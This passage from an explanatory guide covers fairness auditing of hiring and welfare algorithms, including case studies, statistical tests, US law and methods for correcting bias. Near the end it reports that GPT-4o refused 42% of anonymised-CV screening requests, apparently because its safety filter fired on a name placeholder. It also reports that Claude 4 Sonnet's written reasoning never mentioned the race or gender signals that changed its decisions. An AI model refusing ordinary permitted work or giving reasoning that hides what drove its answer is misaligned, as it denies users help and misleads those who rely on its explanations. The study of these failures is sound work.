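The term "equal opportunity" can refer to different error rates. In hiring, a positive decision is good for the person, so equal opportunity protects qualified applicants. In criminal justice, "positive" usually means a new arrest, so Corbett-Davies and Goel use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates. An auditor should write down which error hurts the person rather than rely on the name.

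Anyone choosing a criterion also needs to know why base rates differ before building those differences into it. Label bias may have exaggerated or hidden the differences, or they may be accurate but result from injustice, as when pupils from poorly funded schools have lower grades. Either way, error rates and calibration are calculated from the recorded outcome, while demographic parity does not use it. Altering the records to make base rates equal is not a reliable solution. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who did this with hiring data. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies.

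### When equal treatment ignores a relevant difference

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that a system should sometimes treat groups differently, which most fairness tests penalise. For example, the United States military draft applies only to men, so a language model that gives men and women the same answer about whether they can be drafted misinforms one group. They also suggest that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist, a difference that a content filter would miss if it treated the two insults alike.

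Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases *difference awareness*. They tested ten language models with 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios. Some questions test facts about groups, as in the draft example, and others test value judgements, as in the example about insults. The researchers separate both from tests of association, such as linking a job with one sex, because each calls for a different remedy. They found that difference awareness is distinct from the kinds of fairness that other tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias could make it worse. A developer who trains a model to ignore group membership in every case may therefore make the model less fair to people whose situation differs.

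A risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending, so Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. But a real difference between groups does not always justify different treatment. Airports search everyone's bags although passengers pose different risks, and many people would consider it unfair to search only the riskier groups. Whether to use a difference depends on whether it is accurate, whom using it helps, and what using it implies about them.

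### Questions that select a criterion

An auditor can narrow the choice by putting these questions to the organisation and to people whom the system affects:

1. **Should the organisation make this decision at all, and could it make the consequences less severe?** A change here may matter more than any criterion.
2. **Can anyone trust the label?** If not, error rates, PPV and calibration will all mislead, and the auditor needs a better label or a comparison of selection rates.
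3. **Does a positive decision help or harm the person?** This determines which error rate to compare first.
4. **Does a person interpret the score?** If so, check group calibration, including for groups such as women within each race.
5. **How far apart are the base rates, and why?** If they are close, or the model is very accurate, it may satisfy several criteria within a small tolerance.
6. **Is group membership relevant to the right answer?** If it is, identical treatment may be the fault.
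7. **What does the law require?** American employers, for instance, must consider the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

In the hiring example, selection helps the applicant, so the main concern is that capable people will miss interviews. This favors equal opportunity as the criterion, and the model fails it because its false negative rates are 20% for one group and 40% for the other. But the label is a manager's opinion, so the employer should have some of the work regraded blind to check it, and compare selection rates in the meantime. The employer should also record its criterion and the gap it will tolerate before seeing the results, because there are so many criteria that almost any model will pass one of them.

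## Testing outcomes for small and overlapping groups

After choosing a criterion, the auditor tests whether the system meets it. A single result for the whole system isn't enough, because the system can treat two groups similarly on average and still reject one far more often for particular jobs.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American agencies issued in 1978. With few applicants an impact ratio can fall below the rule's threshold of 0.8 by chance, so auditors usually add a significance test. If s₁ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, s₂ that of the group of interest, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, then

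z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The hiring model selected 50 of 100 people from group A and 25 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.5 and z is 3.65, so the model fails both tests. The same formula can compare detection rates, the shares of good workers the model selected, which were 40 of 50 in group A and 18 of 30 in group B. This gives a z of 1.94, just short of significance, even though the model misses good workers from group B twice as often as those from group A.

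Adverse impact is not automatically illegal. An employer can defend a procedure as job-related and necessary for the business, and an applicant can reply that an equally effective alternative would exclude fewer people.

### A vendor that passed overall

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest without a person reading their applications.

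| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Every group passed the four-fifths rule overall, which matches the vendor's published analysis. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of the group's total. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed, an average shortfall of 29 percentage points. The positions with an adverse impact on Asian applicants received 14.7% of that group's applications,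 and another 29,320 would have passed at the most-selected group's rate.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates how an average can hide disparities in particular jobs with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Here, many positions with small gaps probably diluted a smaller number with large ones. Gaps in opposite directions cancelling out is probably not the main explanation, since very few positions had an adverse impact on White applicants.

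The last column of the table adjusts for the number of tests. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no real gap exists. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks m tests from smallest to largest p-value. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups' true rates are equal. The correction finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m and flags every test up to that rank. On average, at most about 5% of the flagged results should then be false alarms.

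Missing data make the extent of the problem uncertain. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants whose race they knew, and expect they undercounted the affected positions and people. The ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

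The study also can't show why the gaps arose. In an interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*), Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone who has lived in poverty may approach risk differently. She adds that the employees whose data trained the models may not have been diverse. The researchers had no measure of whether the models picked good workers or whether a less discriminatory model was available. Their results would justify investigating the affected positions but don't establish that any employer broke the law.

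### Rejected by every employer

People who applied for several jobs often got the same answer each time. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. Employers also shared 42 of the models, although few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

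The researchers then simulated how 939 of the applicants would have fared with 495 models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the simulated applicants chose among jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

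For comparison, the team reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejections in that experiment matched the independent baseline. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters made the fictitious applicants equally appealing apart from the traits under study. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that don't share software will tend to reject some of the same people. The pymetrics results show that rejections were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from using one vendor.

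Philosophers disagree about whether such correlation is unjust. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, has argued that people whom a shared algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably object to it if there were an easy alternative, such as adding some randomness to each firm's choices. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If they share a ranking, the first firm takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up, so one person goes without a job, just as one would if the firms used different rankings.

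A shared algorithm could still concentrate the harm on one group. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this happens if every available algorithm ranks some group last, whereas using several algorithms with different biases might give each group a few jobs. Under other assumptions, separate algorithms are more likely than a shared one to exclude a whole group. They add that discrimination is easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. Their strongest objection to sharing is that several equally good algorithms together provide more information about candidates than one does.

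Shared hiring algorithms don't necessarily leave more people jobless, but when a model misjudges a capable person, other employers using the same model will repeat the mistake. An auditor with a vendor's data can check for this by counting how many people fail every screening and comparing the later job performance of those whom some employer hired anyway with that of people who passed.

### How many people a test needs

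A test's *power* is the chance that it will detect a real gap of a given size. To compare detection rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

true positives. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table also shows how large a random sample must be to contain that many true positives from a group that makes up 3% of the population and has a base rate of 10%.

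| Detection rates | True positives needed per group | Records in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 78 | 26,000 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 97,000 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 363,000 |

The hiring test had 50 true positives in one group and 30 in the other, too few to detect even a 20-point gap reliably. The last column somewhat overstates the number of records needed, because a random sample would contain many more true positives from the larger group, making the comparison more precise. If the base rate is also 10% in the larger group and the small group has the lower detection rate, about 56,000 records would be enough to distinguish 80% from 70%. Deliberately sampling the small group reduces the number much further, since about 2,900 of its members would supply the 290 true positives.

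An auditor who can't get more data should report a margin of error instead of a pass. In the hiring example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in detection rates runs from −1 to 41 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both equal treatment and a very large gap.

Auditors can sometimes save effort by checking cases one at a time and stopping when the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test of this kind for whether a gap exceeds an agreed tolerance. After each case, the test compares how well the results fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap beyond it. When the gap was close to the tolerance, audits often ended without an answer. Tests of equal opportunity needed more cases than tests of selection rates because they use only people with positive labels. Access to the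 model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes shortened the audit, but helped little when the gap was near the tolerance.

### False alarms in small groups

Small samples can also make a fair system look biased. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited four kinds of model that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Teaching software uses such predictions to decide what students should practise. The researchers plotted each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold, then measured the area between the two curves. This area can't be negative, so random variation makes it positive even when a model treats both groups equally.

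To find out how much of the gap between groups was due to chance, Dang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 200 times and measured the gap again after each shuffle. They used a set of mathematics answers to compare pupils eligible for free school meals, a sign of poverty in the UK, with other pupils. For the most accurate model, the median gap across 195 skills was 0.029 with the real labels and 0.018 with shuffled ones. Without this step, an auditor would have mistaken much of the measured gap for bias.

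Some of the bias was real, since 39 of the 195 skills still had significant gaps after correction for multiple tests. The largest gap was 0.122, compared with 0.023 for all skills together. That count of 39 is an upper bound, because the researchers shuffled individual answers, and answers from the same pupil tend to be alike.

The second dataset held assessment scores from the Open University, with only seven or eight per student. Gaps between age groups were significant for all four models before correction for the audit's 44 tests, but none were significant after it. The result for women and men was significant when the cut-off for a correct score was 40 or 70, but not when it was 60. An auditor should therefore choose the label, the groups and the number of tests before looking at the results.

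### Fairness gerrymandering

Checking attributes one at a time can miss gaps in a dataset. It can also miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of two attributes, a problem that Michael Kearns and colleagues named *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018. Suppose each cell below represents 100 applicants.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
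| Group B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1 for both sex and group, but women from A and men from B each have a ratio of 0.25. A developer can produce this pattern unintentionally by training a model to equalise selection rates between the sexes and between the groups, but not across combinations of the two.

Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 subgroups, counting those that fix only some of the attributes, so testing every one is impractical. Kearns and colleagues therefore proposed limiting

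share of the population in the subgroup × |subgroup's selection rate − overall rate|

for every subgroup in a large collection. Women from A make up a quarter of the applicants and fall 30 points short, so they score 0.075. A subgroup with the same shortfall but only 1% of the applicants scores 0.003. Small subgroups thus get weaker protection, which reflects how little the data can establish about them.

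An auditor can train a second model to find subgroups with unusually low selection rates instead of testing subgroups one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst subgroup can be computationally very hard, so practical searches may miss it. The worst subgroup in one sample will also look worse than it is, because the search picks out subgroups whose rates are low partly by chance. The auditor should therefore retest any subgroup it finds on people who were not part of the search.

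### What multicalibration guarantees

Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to scores. It requires approximate calibration in every subgroup S of a chosen collection, not only within each race or each sex:

|E[Y | R = v, S] − v| ≤ α for every score v,

where α is the tolerance. Subgroups and score bands with very few people are exempt.

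The method starts with any model and repeats three steps:

1. Search for a subgroup and a score band in which the average outcome differs from the average score by more than α.
2. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
3. Search again, and stop when no such case remains.

For example, if only 45% of women from B with scores near 0.60 do well, the method lowers their scores by 0.15. This may disturb the calibration of another subgroup, which a later round corrects. The process must end, because correcting a gap of at least α in the scores of a share μ of people reduces the average squared error by at least μα². That error is always between 0 and 1, so if every correction affects at least a share μ of people, there can be at most 1/(μα²) corrections.

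Multicalibration does not reduce accuracy, at least as measured by squared error on the data used. But the guarantee covers only subgroups in the collection that the search can find, and it holds for new people only if there is enough data. Selection rates and error rates may still differ between groups, for the reasons given in the impossibility theorems. If managers underrate women from B, multicalibration will match the scores more closely to those unfair ratings.

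### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit and publish its impact ratios. The city's rules require ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, so an audit would reveal the pattern in the table above. However, auditors may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

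Bommasani and colleagues point out that city guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, and that the example in the guidance appears to merge all the positions. An audit of pymetrics on that basis could report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without identifying the positions with adverse impact. The researchers recommend a separate ratio for each position. This makes the samples smaller, so auditors would also need to publish applicant numbers and margins of error.

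Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing report may mean that the employer broke the law or that it considered itself exempt. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation. These penalties are unlikely to deter employers if the city can't tell which ones broke the law.

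### Changing the model after it passes

An audit also says little about a system that its owner later changes. Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a dishonest company could get away with if its new model had to agree with the audited one only on the cases the auditor had checked. The company can widen the gap by accepting people from the favoured group whom the old model rejected, and rejecting people from the other group whom it accepted. If there are N such people, the auditor checks B cases and the larger group has s members, the company can increase the gap in selection rates by at least

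(N − B) / s.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the audited model selects half of each, so N is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 cases, the company can create a gap of 80 percentage points, even if the auditor picked the cases that best limit the gap.

This is a worst case, because it assumes a model that can give any answer to any person. When Verma and colleagues tried the attack with ordinary models, the gaps were smaller than the formula allows. Checking more cases reduced them further but did not eliminate them. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an owner who falsifies answers during the audit once the measured gap looks bad. Their method can still estimate the gap if the chance of a false answer stays below one half, though it needs more queries.

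Access to the system in use is therefore a stronger safeguard than testing more cases. An auditor can ask for logs of real decisions, choose which ones to examine after the company has made them, and record which version of the model was used for each. This would also reveal harmful changes that the company made by accident.

### Disparate-impact law in the United States

The federal government is withdrawing from the disparate-impact enforcement that made the four-fifths rule important. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14281, from 2025, directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to drop disparate-impact claims. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional.

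The opinion would make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. According to the passages quoted by Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog, courts should presume that a selection practice is job-related unless it is irrational or arbitrary. The applicant would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparity. The pymetrics study would not meet that standard, because it has no evidence on causes or alternatives. According to Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced the bans on both disparate impact and intentional discrimination, and that the opinion relies on a single justice's concurrence.

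The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to stop collecting employers' figures on workers' race and sex, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The figures helped the agency decide where to look, but they could not have exposed the pymetrics gaps because they covered employees and not rejected applicants.

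Employers are still liable for disparate impact because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for this reason. The law firm Hinckley Allen notes that the federal actions don't bind private employers and that many states are strengthening their own disparate-impact laws. Mills reports that, since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

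### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private lawsuits therefore matter more. The most prominent is against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley and four other applicants over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. In May 2025 a federal court in California let them invite others to join the age claim, a step with a low standard of proof, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed disparate-impact claims under age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

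More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two November filings in which Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each employer configures the tools differently, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027.

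Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over in the case contain no ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants, however many records there are.

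## Correcting the data or the model

The right correction for a gap depends on its cause. If managers underrated group B, the employer needs a better label, just as the hospital algorithm needed one closer to health than to cost. If the model's error on B is still falling as records accumulate, the employer needs more records. Often neither is available, or a gap remains afterwards. The developer can then adjust the existing data, the training or the decisions based on the scores.

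| Method | What the developer changes | What it needs | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | How much each record counts in training | The group of each training record | Correct a wrong label |
| Resampling | How many records each group has | The group of each training record | Add information about a small group |
| Synthetic examples | The data, by adding artificial records | Enough real records to imitate | Represent people whom the real records lack |
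| Relabelling | Some of the labels | Evidence of the direction in which labels err | Identify the people whom managers misjudged |
| Constrained training | The goal of training, which now includes a fairness criterion | Group labels and a chosen criterion | Satisfy criteria that conflict |
| Worst-group training | The goal of training, which becomes the error of the worst-served group | Group labels, including in the data used for tuning | Make up for missing features |
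| Group-specific thresholds | The score that each group needs | The group of every person the system judges | Improve the ranking within a group |

### Reweighing in four cells

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed reweighing for data in which one group has more favourable labels than another. Each record with group g and label y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have group g and label y if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually do. Suppose the 200 employees from the hiring example were the training data. Half belong to group A and 40% have good ratings, so if the two were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 40 people would be in A with a good rating, but there are actually 50.

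| | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good rating | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| A, poor rating | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| B, good rating | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |
| B, poor rating | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |

With these weights, 40% of each group has a good rating. A model trained on the weighted data can still select the groups at different rates, because a feature such as a forklift licence may predict good work in both groups but be more common in A. The weights also do not correct individual mistakes in the ratings. If a manager gave a capable member of B a poor rating, the training data still labels that person a poor worker, with slightly less weight.

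Kamiran and Calders also proposed relabelling. A preliminary model scores everyone, and the developer then changes poor ratings to good for the highest-scoring people in B and good ratings to poor for the lowest-scoring people in A. In this example, ten changes in each group would bring both to 40% good ratings. This is defensible if blind regrading has shown that managers misjudged people like these. Without such evidence, the developer is making up outcomes, and testing the model against the altered labels can't show whether it is accurate.

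Resampling changes the number of records instead of their weights. Copying records from a small group adds no new information and can make a model fit those few people too closely, as Tan and colleagues note. Discarding records from the large group avoids this problem but wastes data. Creating synthetic records is a compromise. The best-known method, SMOTE, creates a record between two similar real ones, so an employee with two years' experience and a test score of 60 and another with four years and a score of 70 might yield a synthetic record with three years and a score of 65. If no real member of B in the data changed careers, the model will learn little from the synthetic records about people who did.

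### Changing the training or the threshold

Constrained training looks for the most accurate model that keeps a gap within a limit, for example

|selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ 0.05.

In practice, the software adds a penalty for the gap between groups and raises it until the gap is within the set limit. Worst-group training repeatedly shifts weight to the group with the highest current error. Adversarial training uses a second model to predict people's group from the first model's internal state, and penalizes the first model when those predictions are accurate.

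Setting a different threshold for each group does not require retraining the model. The hiring model missed 12 of the 30 good workers in B. Suppose that lowering B's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would admit 6 of them, along with 9 of the 63 poor workers the model had correctly rejected. B's selection rate would rise from 25% to 40%, and its false negative rate would fall from 40% to 20%, the same as A's, which would satisfy equal opportunity. But the share of good workers among those selected from B would fall from 72% to 60%, compared with 80% in A, so the model would be further from predictive parity.

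### Simple balancing against complex methods

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky et al., 2021) compared simple and complex corrections on four standard datasets that contain strong shortcuts. In one, 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, so a model trained to detect blond hair may learn to detect women instead. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model did worst, such as blond men.

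| Method | Group labels in training? | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% |
| Training again with extra copies of the first model's mistakes | No | 74.1% |
| Reweighting by label only | No | 76.2% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | Yes | 78.8% |
| Worst-group training | Yes | 80.5% |

Worst-group training led overall only because of one dataset, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another. There it beat the next-best method by 8.4 points. On the other three datasets it averaged 81.3%, while cutting the groups to equal size averaged 82.2%. In a set of bird pictures, the smallest group had 56 images, so cutting every group to that size left only 224 of 4,795 images, but it still gave the best result of any method. Cutting the groups was also about seven times faster than worst-group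 training.

Every method depended on group labels in the validation data, the records a developer uses to compare settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. A developer who can label only some records should therefore label the validation set first.

Balancing is less effective when a model learns from captioned pictures. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP-style models on a billion image-text pairs each. They distinguished a model's overall bias toward "man" or "woman" from its tendency to link one sex with an occupation. Switching to balanced data for just the last 10% of training considerably reduced the overall bias, but the link with occupations weakened only in proportion to the time spent on balanced data.

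Even when the data are balanced, a model can relearn a link between sex and occupation through related objects. If half of the pilots in the data are women, the model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits resemble machines and other pictures may tie machines to men. Balancing the sexes across such objects reduced the general preference further but made the occupational links worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many requirements at once. Balancing also tended to improve classification but harm searches that match pictures with captions. Better filtering and a newer design seemed to remove that problem, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing alone is not enough for fair behaviour in later uses.

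Gains on standard datasets don't always carry over to other tasks. Dang and colleagues tried reweighing and adversarial training on their four kinds of model for predicting students' answers. Neither method noticeably reduced the gap between groups in any version that kept its accuracy, even when the adversary could guess a student's group no better than chance. This may be because the models lacked information about the poorer students, which reweighing can't add.

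Similar problems arise with hospital data. Among the X-ray models Yang and colleagues tested, those with the smallest gaps between groups at one hospital were not the fairest choice for new hospitals. When Tan and colleagues added emergency patients to the training data for urgent admissions at a Boston hospital, accuracy rose by 1.6 points for White patients and fell by 4.2 points for Black patients. The urgent records included only 17 Black patients, so the fall could be due to chance.

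### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The fullest public record of a correction that failed in use comes from Amsterdam, which built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city released its code and documents immediately because it was confident it had designed a fair system. The city also ran the reporters' tests on personal data that it could not legally share.

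Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first check, flag fewer people and find more real errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a model with 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that their labels were open to interpretation.

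From autumn 2021, the city consulted the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, whose comments led it to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment altogether, but the city continued. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

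The city then ran the model on a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It judged the model by the share of each whole group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published these shares for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
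|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's criterion, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The last row shows the opposite disparity, with flags more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply base rates of 60% for non-Dutch and 47% for Dutch applicants, so the criteria were bound to conflict. Caseworkers, by contrast, were biased against women and Dutch nationals, whom they wrongly flagged more often.

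The city corrected only for nationality, by reweighting the four cells. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among applications that deserved investigation, and did the reverse among those that did not. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But this widened the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not checked. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

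Between June and August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

Part of this failure probably came from a threshold that was far too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. The reversal is harder to explain than the number of flags, and chance may have contributed. If half of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 2.2 percentage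 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Lighthouse Reports also found that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he could not have justified using a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

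Testing on live applications exposed a fault the earlier test had missed, and stopping the pilot limited the harm. The council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate, but it also had objections about fundamental rights and proportionality that reweighting could not have resolved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, asked why the city did not look for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts likewise argues for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of applying "some optimization on top" afterwards.

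### Correcting language models that screen applicants

Employers who screen CVs with a language model usually rent it, so they can't reweight its training data. The easiest correction is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on CVs that were identical except for the names. In a simple test, the instructions reduced racial and gender gaps almost to zero.

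The gaps returned when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, the racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

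These gaps reached 12 points, and all of them favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for, say, male and female names and took the difference as a direction, u, of length 1. If b is the midpoint between the two averages along that direction, the edit replaces each activation v with

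v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u.

If CVs with male names average 4 along the direction and those with female names average 2, the edit moves every CV to 3 and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it.

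Later studies largely support the finding about instructions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese CVs to five models, which scored women 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the names nearly eliminated the gap, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of requests, apparently because the name placeholder triggered its safety filter. CVs also contain clues other than names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs with subtler social markers and reported that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias.

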